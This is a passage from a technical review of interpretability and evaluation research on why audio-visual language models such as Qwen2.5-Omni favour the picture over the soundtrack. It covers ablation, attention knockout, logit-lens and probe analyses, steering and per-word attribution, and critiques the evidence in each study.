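| Model | Foreground, present | Foreground, absent | Background, present | Background, absent |
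|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.2 | 27.3 | 63.4 | 39.5 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 52.6 | 30.4 |
| MiniCPM | 39.4 | 19.3 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| ImageBind-LLM | 28.5 | 21.2 | 44.5 | 20.5 |

Even Qwen2.5-Omni failed to reject an absent foreground sound almost three-quarters of the time. One likely cause is that visible actions suggest a sound, and three of the four models score lower on absent sounds in the foreground than in the background. Another is the wording of the questions. "Where is the music coming from?" assumes that there is music, and a model may accept that premise without using either input. In the printed example, there was no music, but VideoLLaMA 2 answered that it came from the person's handbag.

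The answer key is also not fully reliable, because it depends on which sounds Qwen2.5-Omni detected. This probably favours that model on sounds that are present. If it missed a faint hiss, a question about the hiss could end up in the "absent" group, and a model that detected the hiss would be marked wrong. The manual review removed repetitive and badly formed questions, but the paper doesn't mention anyone listening for missed sounds.

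In *EgoAVU*, an earlier paper from the same team, Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) had models caption 200 clips three times, from the picture alone, from the sound alone and from both. They checked by hand whether details in the separate captions appeared correctly in the joint one. For Qwen2.5-Omni, 54.3% of the audio details and 25.4% of the visual details were missing or wrong, compared with 68.2% and 31.2% for MiniCPM-o. The joint captions left sounds out or attached them to the wrong event.

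Without the picture, these models reported many sounds that were missing from their joint captions. This fits visual bias well but doesn't prove it. The request changed along with the input, and a caption of both modalities has less room for sound. Asking for the sound alone in both runs, with and without the picture, would remove this problem. Some details in the sound-only captions may also have been wrong, in which case the joint caption was right to omit them.

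### When the other input fills the gap

Ablation underestimates how much a model uses an input if the other input can supply the same answer. Suppose that a model can identify a sound by ear with probability $a$ and guess it from the picture with probability $v$, independently, and that it answers correctly if either works. Removing the sound lowers its accuracy by

$$\left[1-(1-a)(1-v)\right] - v = a(1-v)$$

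If a model can identify 60% of sounds from the audio and can independently guess 80% from the picture, removing the audio lowers its accuracy only from 92% to 80%. A tester who saw only the 12-point drop would badly underestimate how well the model can identify sounds from audio.

Chen and colleagues replaced the soundtracks of matching clips in MMA-Bench with silence and still asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B about the sound. Its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 54.4%. The right answer was usually visible, and the real soundtrack seems to have made the model choose a wrong label more often. Replacing the video with black frames lowered its accuracy on the same question to 33.7%.

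Their training on mismatched clips changed this. The retrained model got 88.1% of the sound questions right with the original clips, 82.5% with black frames and 16.2% with silence. It had stopped guessing from the picture, so its accuracy fell sharply without sound. On questions about the picture, the original model got 45.3% right with black frames, presumably by guessing from the sound, while the retrained model got 8.5%. Low accuracy is the better result here because the evidence for the correct answer had been removed.

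A score can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to guessing. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks for a video assistant, removed the audio or the picture for four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct. Most scores fell, but on some tasks removing the audio made little difference because the models were already failing and just gave a different wrong answer. The audio could also interfere, since models sometimes mistook speech in the video for a new instruction from the user. On one task Gemini 3 Pro scored higher with sound alone, apparently because its replies became more colloquial, which the scoring rewarded.

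### Black frames and silence as inputs

An ablated clip still gives the model something to process, especially if the model can't run without one of its inputs. LAVCap can't, because of the way it mixes the two. It adds picture vectors $h_v$ to the sound vectors $h_a$ using a table of weights $Q$:

$$\hat{h}_a = h_a + Q h_v, \qquad \sum_j Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_a}$$

$N_a$ is the number of sound vectors. The weights are larger for picture vectors that resemble the sound vector, but they add up to the same total for every sound vector, whatever the picture contains. If all the frames are black, LAVCap still has to mix black-frame vectors into its representation of the sound, whereas ordinary attention could give them weights close to zero.

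Rho and colleagues' LAVCap scored about 6% lower when trained on sound alone than when trained with both inputs, and the finished model scored about 15% lower when given blank frames. The 6% drop measures what a captioner gains from having pictures in training, while the 15% drop measures how much a trained captioner depends on getting the kind of input it is used to. The comparison is loose because the sound-only version also lacked the alignment step, but the 6% figure is the better guide to whether pictures are useful.

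*OmniVideo-R1* (2026) attributes its model's lower scores without audio to the same mismatch between training and testing, since the model was trained with both picture and sound. On tasks that need the audio, though, the missing information would lower the scores anyway. Silence also affects models' output. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, found that adding it changed models' answers to text-only questions, and Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, found a related problem in captions.

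General omni-modal models are easier to test by removing an input. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, was trained partly on silent video and on sound without pictures, so a tester can leave an input out instead of replacing it with something blank. For a captioner like LAVCap, the best available check is to try several replacements. If silence, noise and another clip's soundtrack all had similar effects, the result would be less likely to depend on the choice of replacement, but on AudioCaps the effects differed by more than a factor of two.

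### Audio bias in LAVCap and visual bias elsewhere

LAVCap's audio bias is compatible with the visual bias of general omni-modal models. Ishikawa and colleagues tested LAVCap in nearly the same way that Selvakumar and colleagues exposed the visual bias, and both groups used AudioCaps clips. When the picture came from another clip, LAVCap's score against the sound references fell by 30%, and Qwen2.5-Omni's audio fidelity fell by about 62%. The two tests used different scores and paired the clips differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both models did worse with the wrong picture.

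LAVCap and general models therefore differ in degree, plausibly because of their training. LAVCap learned from captions in which mentioning a silent object seldom helped, while general models learn from large amounts of images and video in which it usually does. Two retraining results support this explanation. LAVCap, with the same design, became much more dependent on the picture after training on captions that described it. Chen and colleagues' retrained Qwen2.5-Omni changed in the opposite direction, with the same questions and scoring.

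## Blocking one input inside the model

Attention knockout stops chosen positions in the model from attending to others at chosen layers. It leaves the clip intact, so it avoids the side effects of black frames and silence. Selvakumar and colleagues used it on the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni. When they stopped the words of a caption from attending to the picture, the model described mismatched soundtracks considerably better.

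### Closing part of the attention mask

The attention mask already stops each position from reading later ones. Knockout extends it to some earlier positions. If $T$ is the set of positions that should stop reading, $S$ is the set they should no longer read, and $c$ is the layer at the centre of the block, then

$$M^{(\ell)}_{t,s} = -\infty \quad \text{for } t \in T,\ s \in S,\ c-4 \le \ell \le c+4$$

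In Selvakumar and colleagues' experiments, $T$ is the caption's own words and $S$ is either all the picture positions or all the sound positions. They applied the block to nine of the model's 36 layers at a time, moved it through the model, and scored the captions from each placement.

Knockout slightly strengthens the remaining inputs, because their attention weights must still add up to one. If a caption word gives 30% of its attention to the picture, 10% to the sound and 60% to text, blocking the picture raises the sound's share to about 14%.

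The block is also incomplete. Information from the picture can still reach the caption words directly at layers outside the nine, or through the instruction, whose positions come after the clip and may already contain information from it. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the model made little use of the blocked input.

Blocking the picture's positions can also block information from the soundtrack. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, illustrate this with a clip that a model labels "squash" with its sound and "tennis" without it. When they copied the vectors at the picture positions from the run with sound into the run without, the answer changed back to "squash", so those positions evidently held information from the soundtrack. Cascone and colleagues likewise distinguish the position a model reads from where the information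 there came from. If this also happens in captioning, blocking the picture's positions removes some of the sound information too, and the improvement on mismatched clips came despite that loss.

### Four combinations of clip and instruction

Selvakumar and colleagues ran the test with "describe what you see", scored for visual fidelity, and "describe what you hear", scored for audio fidelity. These are the approximate changes:

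| Clip | Instruction | Sound blocked | Picture blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | "describe what you see" | no clear change | falls about 10%, from the middle layers on |
| aligned | "describe what you hear" | falls about 10% | falls about 10% |
| mismatched | "describe what you see" | no clear change | falls about 40% in the last layers |
| mismatched | "describe what you hear" | falls up to 50% in the last layers | rises about 50% in the last layers |

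On aligned clips, each input can make up for the other, as in the ablation tests. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude from the small loss of audio fidelity that the model infers the sound from the picture instead of using the soundtrack. But the model may do this only when the soundtrack is blocked.

Mismatched clips remove this backup because the picture contains nothing useful about the new soundtrack. Blocking the sound now lowers the score by up to half, so the model uses the soundtrack to some extent even when the picture contradicts it. If blocking the picture raises the score, the picture was interfering.

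The size of the improvement is less clear. Selvakumar and colleagues describe it as a relative gain of about 50% that brings the score close to that of aligned clips. A 50% gain on their average of 23% would give about 35%, far short of the 60% for aligned clips. Both descriptions can hold only if the starting score was about 40%. That is possible, because the 23% was probably measured with the joint instruction instead of "describe what you hear".

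Some of the gain may also come from the model inventing fewer sounds. A caption scores higher if it drops the invented helicopter noise, even if it adds nothing about the child. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since a caption that names none of the real sounds scores close to zero. Counting only the real sounds that captions mention, with and without the block, would separate the two effects.

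In one printed example, a clip shows a dog chasing a chicken, with typing on the soundtrack. VideoLLaMA 2.1's first caption described barking and scored 0. With the picture blocked, its caption described typing on a keyboard and scored 1. The instruction also changed, from the joint one to "describe what you hear", which may have contributed to the improvement.

An example from MiniCPM-o 2.6 is more convincing because the instruction stays the same. In the aligned clip where a man speaks while paper crumples, the model's original caption left out the man. With the picture blocked, the caption included both the crumpling and a male voice, and its score rose from 0.5 to 1.

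The results vary between models. Blocking the picture drastically improved VideoLLaMA 2.1's descriptions of sound that didn't match the picture. MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less on those clips, but it also improved on clips whose sound and picture matched, where Qwen2.5-Omni got worse. Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that MiniCPM-o passes information from the clip to the caption across more than nine layers, in which case their block would stop only part of it.

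### Words decoded at the sound positions

If blocking the picture brings out sounds that the caption would otherwise omit, the model must have information about them. The logit lens is a way to look for it. To choose the next word, a model multiplies the vector at its last position by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from any position $i$ and any layer $\ell$:

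$$z_i^{\ell} = W_U h_i^{\ell}$$

The token with the highest score is the word that the vector most resembles. Selvakumar and colleagues looked up this token at every sound position and found words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. The words became meaningful mainly in the last five layers. They often named the source of a sound, less often the action, and rarely a quality such as "light music".

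The judge then scored how well the decoded words covered the sounds in the reference:

| Model | Decoded words | Captions of mismatched clips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

Selvakumar and colleagues attribute the gap to knowledge the model has but leaves out of its caption. The first column measures recall, however, and only the second penalises invented sounds. Suppose the only sound is a siren. A decoded list with "siren", "engine" and "dog" has perfect recall, but a caption that mentions all three would lose marks for the engine and the dog.

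A list of decoded words is also much longer than a caption. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ten seconds of sound fill about 250 positions, and each position gives a word at every layer. The last five layers alone would give about 1,250 words, many of them repeats. With that many words, some common sounds will match by chance. To estimate how many, a tester could score the same words against the reference for a different clip. Without that baseline, or a recall score for the captions, the size of the gap is unknown.

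There is still good reason to think a gap exists. Selvakumar and colleagues found the right sounds among the decoded words even when the captions left them out completely, and a penalty for invented details can't explain those cases. The knockout results also show that a model can sometimes use this information when its access to the picture is blocked.

But visual interference may not fully explain the gap. MiniCPM-o has the largest gap, at 53 points, yet it improved less than the other two models when Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the picture. Either the nine-layer block was too narrow for this model, or much of what the lens detects never becomes usable in a caption.

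### Whether the last layers matter

Selvakumar and colleagues locate the conflict between picture and sound in the deepest layers. They also measured the attention from caption words to each input. Attention to the sound was 40% to 50% in the first few layers and close to zero afterwards, while attention to the picture rose to between 20% and 40% in the middle and later layers. Blocking the sound in the last layers reduced audio fidelity by up to half, even though attention to it there was close to zero, so a very small amount of attention can evidently carry important information.

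A model can also attend heavily to an input in layers where blocking it barely changes accuracy. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 3B model on multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos. Attention to the picture jumped at layer 31, but nearly all of it went to a few positions, usually the first patch of a frame. These were attention sinks, positions that attract attention because their vectors are unusually large. Blocking all attention from text to picture and sound from layer 31 on changed accuracy from 42.2% to 42.5%.

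In the experiments, information from the clip moved into the question's tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the answer in later layers. Blocking the answer position from reading the clip directly made almost no difference. Deleting all the picture and sound positions after layer 26 lowered the score on questions about what someone said by only half a point.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the deep-layer integration in Selvakumar and colleagues' work may really be attention to sinks. That could explain the attention figures, but it doesn't easily explain why captions changed when the late layers lost access to the clip. A block centred on layer 31 covers layers 27 to 35, which weren't needed for multiple-choice answers.

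The likelier explanation is that the tasks differ, a possibility Suharitdamrong and colleagues allow for. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, and the question's tokens can collect all the information needed to choose it. A caption may run to a hundred words about details that "describe what you hear" doesn't mention, so the model may have to attend to the clip again as it writes. Nobody has yet compared the two routes on the same mismatched captions by blocking the instruction's access to the clip in one run and the caption's access in another.

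### Interference at the question's own tokens

Zhang and colleagues looked for the point where misleading information enters. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the AVHBench questions about whether an object is making a sound or is visible. For questions the model answered correctly, they blocked the modality the question needed, in windows of seven layers. Blocking that modality from the question's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer much more than blocking it from the position where the model writes the answer. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, and VideoLLaMA 2 showed the same pattern.

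For questions that the model got wrong, Zhang and colleagues blocked the misleading input, which came from the modality the question didn't ask about. They used the logit lens at the question's tokens to measure how strongly these pointed to the object being asked about, such as a visible but silent piano. Some signal is inevitable because the question names the object. But blocking the misleading input at these tokens weakened the signal in more than 90% of examples at every layer from 10 to 20. The right answer's score also recovered more than when they blocked the misleading input at the writing position.

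This comparison somewhat favours the question, because the question spans many tokens and the writing position is only one. It also covers only layers 10 to 20, while the improvement in Selvakumar and colleagues' captions came in the last layers. The comparison therefore shows that the question is an important route for interference in short answers, but it does not show that the late route is unimportant in captions.

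Other work broadly supports this account. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), by several of the same researchers, finds that early attention layers pass information from all inputs to the instruction's tokens. Deeper layers then determine which input the model follows, mostly through a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that in omni-modal models, information found only in the picture begins to affect the decision at earlier layers than information found only in the sound. This earlier effect might help the picture outweigh the sound, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

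### Steering the question towards the right input

Zhang and colleagues used their finding to develop SECRET, a remedy that requires no training. The model first processes the question alone and identifies whether it concerns sound or picture, with almost perfect accuracy. It then processes the clip and question in three versions, up to a chosen layer. One version is unmodified. In another, the question's tokens can't attend to the misleading modality, which gives a vector $h_i^{+}$ at each question position $i$. In the third, they can't attend to the relevant modality, which gives $h_i^{-}$.

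The difference between the last two vectors points from the wrong evidence towards the right evidence. SECRET stretches or shrinks this difference to the length of the ordinary vector $h_i$ and adds it:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert}{\lVert h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \rVert}\,\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Suppose a vector had only two numbers, and the first reflected evidence from the sound. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), $h_i^{+}$ is (4, 4) and $h_i^{-}$ is (2, 4), the difference is (2, 0). The original vector has length 5, so the method scales the difference to (5, 0) and adds it to get (8, 4). The correction is as long as the original vector, however small the difference was. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model writes its answer.

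These are the accuracies on AVHBench, in percent:

| Model | Sound questions, before | After | Picture questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 75.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 73.0 | 82.7 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77.0 | 81.1 | 76.6 | 81.6 |

The gains on picture questions show that sound can mislead these models too. For Qwen3-Omni, they are slightly larger than the gains on sound questions.

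Zhang and colleagues also tested captioning, using clips with mismatched audio and video and the instruction "describe what you hear". They compared SECRET with a version that applied the correction at the writing position instead. As before, a good result has high target overlap and low distractor overlap.

| Model | Correction | Target overlap | Distractor overlap | Judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
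| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | none | 17.7 | 5.2 | 3.12 |
| | at the writing position | 17.2 | 5.1 | 3.05 |
| | at the question | 17.4 | 4.6 | 3.76 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | none | 13.9 | 20.2 | 2.93 |
| | at the writing position | 14.8 | 17.6 | 3.18 |
| | at the question | 14.4 | 12.8 | 3.57 |

SECRET gets the highest judge score for both models, but target overlap hardly changes. Since the judge subtracts points for leakage, most of the improvement may come from not describing the picture, though word overlap could miss some gains in describing the sound.

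The comparison also doesn't rule out a correction at the position where the model writes its next word. Zhang and colleagues applied theirs only once, before the first word of the caption, while Selvakumar and colleagues applied their block to every word as the model wrote it, a much stronger intervention. But SECRET's effect on captions suggests that the instruction's tokens matter for free descriptions as well as for yes-or-no answers.

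### False premises in *Senses Wide Shut*

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, tested whether models notice when a question contradicts the clip. They took 500 film clips of one to five minutes and wrote questions that mention one detail in passing and ask about another. In one pair, the true version mentions "a delicate string melody" and the false version "a loud drumbeat", and both ask for a line of dialogue. Besides four ordinary answers, the model can always choose "the visual detail in the question is incorrect" or the same statement about the audio. These are the percentages of correct choices:

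| Model | True premise, picture | True premise, sound | False premise, picture | False premise, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

Qwen2.5-Omni almost never rejected a false premise about the sound. Warning it that the premise might be wrong raised its rejection rate from 16.0% to 40.8% for premises about the picture, but only from 0.6% to 1.0% for premises about the sound. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini rejected far more false premises, but they also rejected many true ones.

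Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe to test whether the open-weight models represented the contradiction internally. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the vector at the last position of the prompt to predict whether the premise is true or false. It can find information that the logit lens misses because it learns its own weights instead of relying on the model's output matrix. In three of the eight models, probes did well even though the lens showed almost nothing.

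The probe might also succeed by spotting odd wording in questions with false premises, so Nguyen and colleagues tried using the question's words alone to predict whether its premise was false. About half the premises were true. The probe for Qwen2.5-Omni was right 79.4% of the time for premises about the picture and 70.4% for those about the sound, while word counts gave 73.4% and 71.4%. The model therefore seems to register false statements about the picture to some extent. For sound, the probe did no better than the word counts, and the same was true of six other models.

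Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models detect a mismatch but fail to act on it. The evidence supports this reasonably well for the picture. They describe the evidence for sound as weaker, but even that overstates it, because the models may not have detected the mismatch in sound at all.

As a further test, Nguyen and colleagues used a probe's prediction to raise the scores of the two rejection options. For Qwen2.5-Omni, average accuracy on false premises rose from about 8% to 51%, but accuracy on true ones fell from about 67% to 56%. They take this as evidence that the internal signal is strong enough to change the model's behaviour. But the probe could still be using the wording of the questions, so a classifier that only counts words might produce some of the same gain. Running the method with such a classifier would show how much of the gain depends on what the model perceived.

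This failure also has a different cause from the one in the captions, since the false information comes from the user's text rather than from a conflicting picture. Removing the video made Qwen3-Omni reject false statements about sound 14 points more often, but it changed the rate by at most one point for six of the other seven models and lowered it for MiniCPM-o. *Senses Wide Shut* therefore supports the idea that a model can hold information it doesn't use, but adds little to the evidence that the picture suppresses the sound.

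### Models without accessible internals

Knockout, the logit lens, probes and steering all require access to the vectors inside a model. Google's interface to Gemini doesn't provide this, so Nguyen and colleagues could test only its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted about half of the false statements about sound. People outside Google can't check whether it failed to detect that these were false or detected it and accepted them anyway. They also can't check whether interference enters at the question's tokens, or whether blocking the picture inside the model would make Gemini's captions include sounds they otherwise omit.

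A tester can still mute a clip, swap its soundtrack or change the instruction, and see how the answer changes. If Gemini named a sound correctly only when the picture was removed, that would be evidence that the picture interferes, but it wouldn't show where in the model this happens. The internal evidence comes from open-weight models, much of it from small versions of Qwen2.5-Omni. Gemini's developers could run the same experiments on their own models.

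## Tracing each word of a caption to picture, sound or text

Attention knockout affects a whole caption, so it can't easily show which words depended on the blocked input. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni's answer about the helicopter clip contains "helicopter" and "child", which probably come from different inputs. Selvakumar and colleagues checked how well a model without sound could predict each word of such answers. Cascone and colleagues split the score behind each word into contributions from picture, sound and text.

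### Replaying a caption through a vision-only model

Many omni-modal models start from a base model that handles only pictures and text, or are trained on largely the same data as one. Selvakumar and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, which takes no audio, to see whether the omni-modal model still behaves like its base model when it describes sound.

Selvakumar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Omni answer "Describe what you hear" for all 500 clips in their set, then replayed each answer one token at a time. At every step, the base model, Qwen2.5-VL, received the picture, the instruction and the answer so far, and ranked all possible next tokens. The base rank is the position of Qwen2.5-Omni's actual next token in that ranking. A rank of 1 means that the base model would have chosen the same token without the soundtrack.

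They repeated the test with InternOmni, whose developers built it directly from the trained weights of InternVL. These are the results for tokens that describe sounds:

| Models | Base model's first choice | Second or third choice | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2.5-VL | 66.06% | 19.30% | 14.63% |
| InternOmni and InternVL | 70.62% | 19.31% | 10.07% |

They also compared the models' full probability distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

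$$D = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here $P$ is Qwen2.5-Omni's probabilities and $Q$ is Qwen2.5-VL's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical, and it would be 0.4 if Qwen2.5-Omni were certain of a token to which Qwen2.5-VL gave a probability of 67%. The measured divergence was 0.4 for the Qwen pair and 0.46 for the InternOmni pair. Selvakumar and colleagues call these values low, but the values cover all tokens, including many like "the" and "of" that any language model can predict.

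In the helicopter clip, the words for the helicopter's sound were Qwen2.5-VL's first choice, while "child speaking" ranked much lower. In another clip, the soundtrack was accelerating vehicles, but the answer described a man speaking into a microphone. Most of that answer was also Qwen2.5-VL's first choice. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that audio contributes very little to the final output.

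### Why a predictable word need not come from the picture

The percentages don't support that conclusion on their own, because the base model also reads the words that Qwen2.5-Omni has already written. Suppose the caption for the street scene is "a siren wails as an ambulance approaches". Nothing in the picture suggests a siren, so "siren" should rank low. But once the base model has read "siren", it can easily predict "wails" and "ambulance". Those two words would then appear not to depend on the soundtrack, even though all three describe something that only the soundtrack contained.

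Words that span several tokens add to the problem, since the first token usually makes the rest easy to predict. The effect may also grow over the course of an answer. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) found that, in models that take images and text, attention to the words already written rises as a response goes on.

A simple control is to replay the same captions through Qwen2.5-VL without the picture. If 50% of the sound tokens were still its first choice, the text alone could account for most of the 66%, and the picture would add only 16 points. Selvakumar and colleagues don't report this control.

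They also don't separate aligned clips from mismatched ones. In the clip of the black bird with its original sound, the base model would probably choose "chirping" first even if Qwen2.5-Omni had identified the chirping from the soundtrack. On mismatched clips, a sound that the base model can predict is usually wrong, so a high percentage there would be much stronger evidence of visual bias.

The comparison is even weaker evidence of where the bias began. Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that omni-modal models may inherit it from their base models or from training data dominated by pictures. InternOmni fits this idea, but any competent vision model might predict "helicopter" from a picture of one. Replaying Qwen2.5-Omni's captions through InternVL would help test the idea. If InternVL predicted this unrelated model's captions just as well, the agreement would show only that both models respond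 to pictures in similar ways.

A word that the base model ranks low is more informative. Neither the picture nor the earlier text made "child speaking" likely, and a child was speaking on the soundtrack. This suggests that Qwen2.5-Omni used the sound for those words, even though it invented the helicopter noise.

### Splitting a word's score with MALT

Cascone and colleagues developed a more direct method, called MALT (Multimodal Attribution via Logit Tracing). It divides the score, or logit, that the model gives the chosen token $y_t$ into parts:

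$$\ell(y_t) = C_V + C_A + C_Q + C_G + C_K + E + \epsilon$$

The first four parts come from the positions the model reads as it writes the token: video ($C_V$), audio ($C_A$), the prompt ($C_Q$) and the caption so far ($C_G$). $C_K$ is a remainder that covers fixed terms in the attention layers and any text before the clip. $E$ comes directly from the input at the writing position, and $\epsilon$ is rounding error. A part can be negative if it lowered the token's score.

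MALT works backwards from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it takes the attention weights as they were when the model wrote the caption. The contribution of position $p$ at layer $l$ is then

$$c^{l}(p) = \sum_h \alpha^{l,h}_p \,\langle r^{l,h}, v^{l,h}_p \rangle$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives the position, $v$ is the value it reads there, and $r$ is the direction that would raise the token's score. The angle brackets measure how far the value points in that direction. Adding up these contributions over all layers and all video positions gives $C_V$, and the other sources work the same way.

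Suppose one attention head gives a picture position a weight of 0.30 and a sound position a weight of 0.05. If the picture's value vector points towards the word with strength 2 and the sound's with strength 20, the picture contributes 0.6 (0.30 × 2) and the sound contributes 1.0 (0.05 × 20). The sound contributes more despite getting a sixth as much attention. This may help explain why blocking the sound in late layers damaged captions in Selvakumar and colleagues' experiments, even though attention to the sound in those layers was close to zero.

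Between the attention steps, other parts of each layer combine information, and there is no single natural way to separate the contributions. MALT splits each interaction equally between its two components. Cascone and colleagues tried other splits, which changed the sizes of the contributions considerably. For words naming sounds in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's captions, the video share ranged from 21% to 37%. But video contributed more than audio in every model under every splitting rule.

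The parts add up to the total with an average error of 0.11% over 74,771 tokens. As Cascone and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the parts are right. The total can be correct even if some of the sound's contribution is wrongly assigned to the picture.

In the paper's opening example, a man is visible and a baby cries outside the frame. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's caption mentions both. Video contributes more than audio to the word "man", and audio contributes more than video to "baby", as one would hope.

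### Words for sources and words for sounds

Cascone and colleagues applied MALT to nine open-weight models and 300 videos from LU-AVS, a dataset with labels for 78 kinds of sound event. The prompt asked for one sentence describing both the scene and its sounds. They looked only at caption words that matched a labelled event, and separated words for the source, such as "baby" or "ambulance", from words for the sound, such as "crying" or "siren".

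These are the shares of the words' total score that came from video and audio positions, in percent:

| Model | Source words, video | Source words, audio | Sound words, video | Sound words, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 41 | 5 | 26 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 33 | 5 | 21 | 8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 23 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 25 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 29 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
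| Ola-7B | 22 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 27 | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 39 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39 | 0 | 29 | 1 |

Video contributes more than audio throughout, but audio matters more for sound words than for source words. Sound words tend to come later in a sentence, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. It remained when Cascone and colleagues reweighted the words so that both groups had the same spread of positions in the caption, except that the larger video-SALMONN model showed a tie in one of the two comparisons.

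The size of video's lead is harder to interpret because a clip usually fills many more video positions than audio positions. In eight of the nine models, the average audio position contributed more than the average video position. Cascone and colleagues rightly warn against treating either video's lead or the per-position average as a measure of importance, since the number of positions depends on how each encoder divides up its input.

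Percentages from different models aren't comparable either, mainly because some models add fixed bias terms to the values and others don't. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, the remainder accounts for 88% of the score of source words and the earlier text for −26%, while in MiniCPM-o 4.5 the remainder accounts for only 15%.

Even a large contribution may not affect which word the model chooses. If the picture adds five points to both "baby" and "child", it helps rule out "ambulance" but doesn't favour either over the other. Cascone and colleagues therefore compared each word with its closest competitor and identified the deciding part of the score, meaning the part that most favoured the chosen word. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's sound words, the deciding part was audio in 19% of cases, video in 26% and the remainder in 41%. For its source words, it was audio in only 3% and video in 51%. Audio was never the most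 common deciding part in any model. One reason may be that the competitor is often a near-synonym, which the sound supports about equally well.

The analysis leaves out the words that matter most for visual bias. The videos have their original soundtracks, and every word in the analysis matches an event that occurs, so the averages exclude invented sounds. They also exclude sounds that the caption omits, such as a siren, because there is no word to trace. MALT could in principle cover these omissions, since it can split the score of a word that the model didn't choose. A tester could trace "siren" where the caption has "engine" and see which source lowered its score.

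### Captions of 50 swapped clips

Cascone and colleagues also ran a smaller test with conflicting inputs. They chose 25 pairs of ten-second clips, such as one of someone hammering nails and another of a bird chirping, and swapped the soundtracks within each pair to make 50 mismatched clips. The prompt still asked for the scene and the sounds, so a complete caption would mention both the event in the picture and the one on the soundtrack.

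| Model | Seen event only | Heard event only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 19 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 21 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 35 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 31 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 28 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Ola-7B | 13 | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 14 | 3 | 27 | 4 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 39 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

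Over all nine models, 54% of captions mentioned only the seen event, 7% only the heard event and 26% both. The models differed widely. Audio-Visual Flamingo mentioned the heard event in its captions for 30 of the 48 clips it could process, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 did so for 2 of 50. Ola-7B, which could process only 46 clips, mentioned the heard event slightly more often than the seen one, so visual bias isn't universal among these models.

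The counts probably understate how much of the sound the captions include, because a program looked for words from each event's label, along with synonyms and related forms. It would probably miss a chainsaw described as "a loud buzzing noise". This should affect heard events more than seen ones, because a chainsaw is easier to name when it is in view.

When a caption from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the heard event, the words for that event drew almost entirely on audio positions, which contributed 5.90 points on average, compared with 0.00 from video. Words for the seen event drew mainly on video, which contributed 8.32 points, compared with 0.19 from audio. In all six models with enough heard words to analyse, audio contributed more to those words than video did, although in MiniCPM-o 4.5 video still contributed 10.40 points, compared with 16.94 from audio.

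This is better evidence for MALT than for balanced perception in the models. If a caption mentions birds when the picture shows only someone hammering nails, the word almost certainly came from the soundtrack, and a good tracing method should show that. The averages exclude every caption in which the model left the birds out, so they don't show how often that happens.

The joint prompt also prevents the test from identifying invented sounds. If a clip shows hammering but its audio has none, "a man hammers nails" is correct and "the sound of hammering" is a hallucination, but the test counts both as mentions of the seen event. Prompting the model to "describe what you hear" on the same clips would largely separate the two.

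### The same words with silence or black frames

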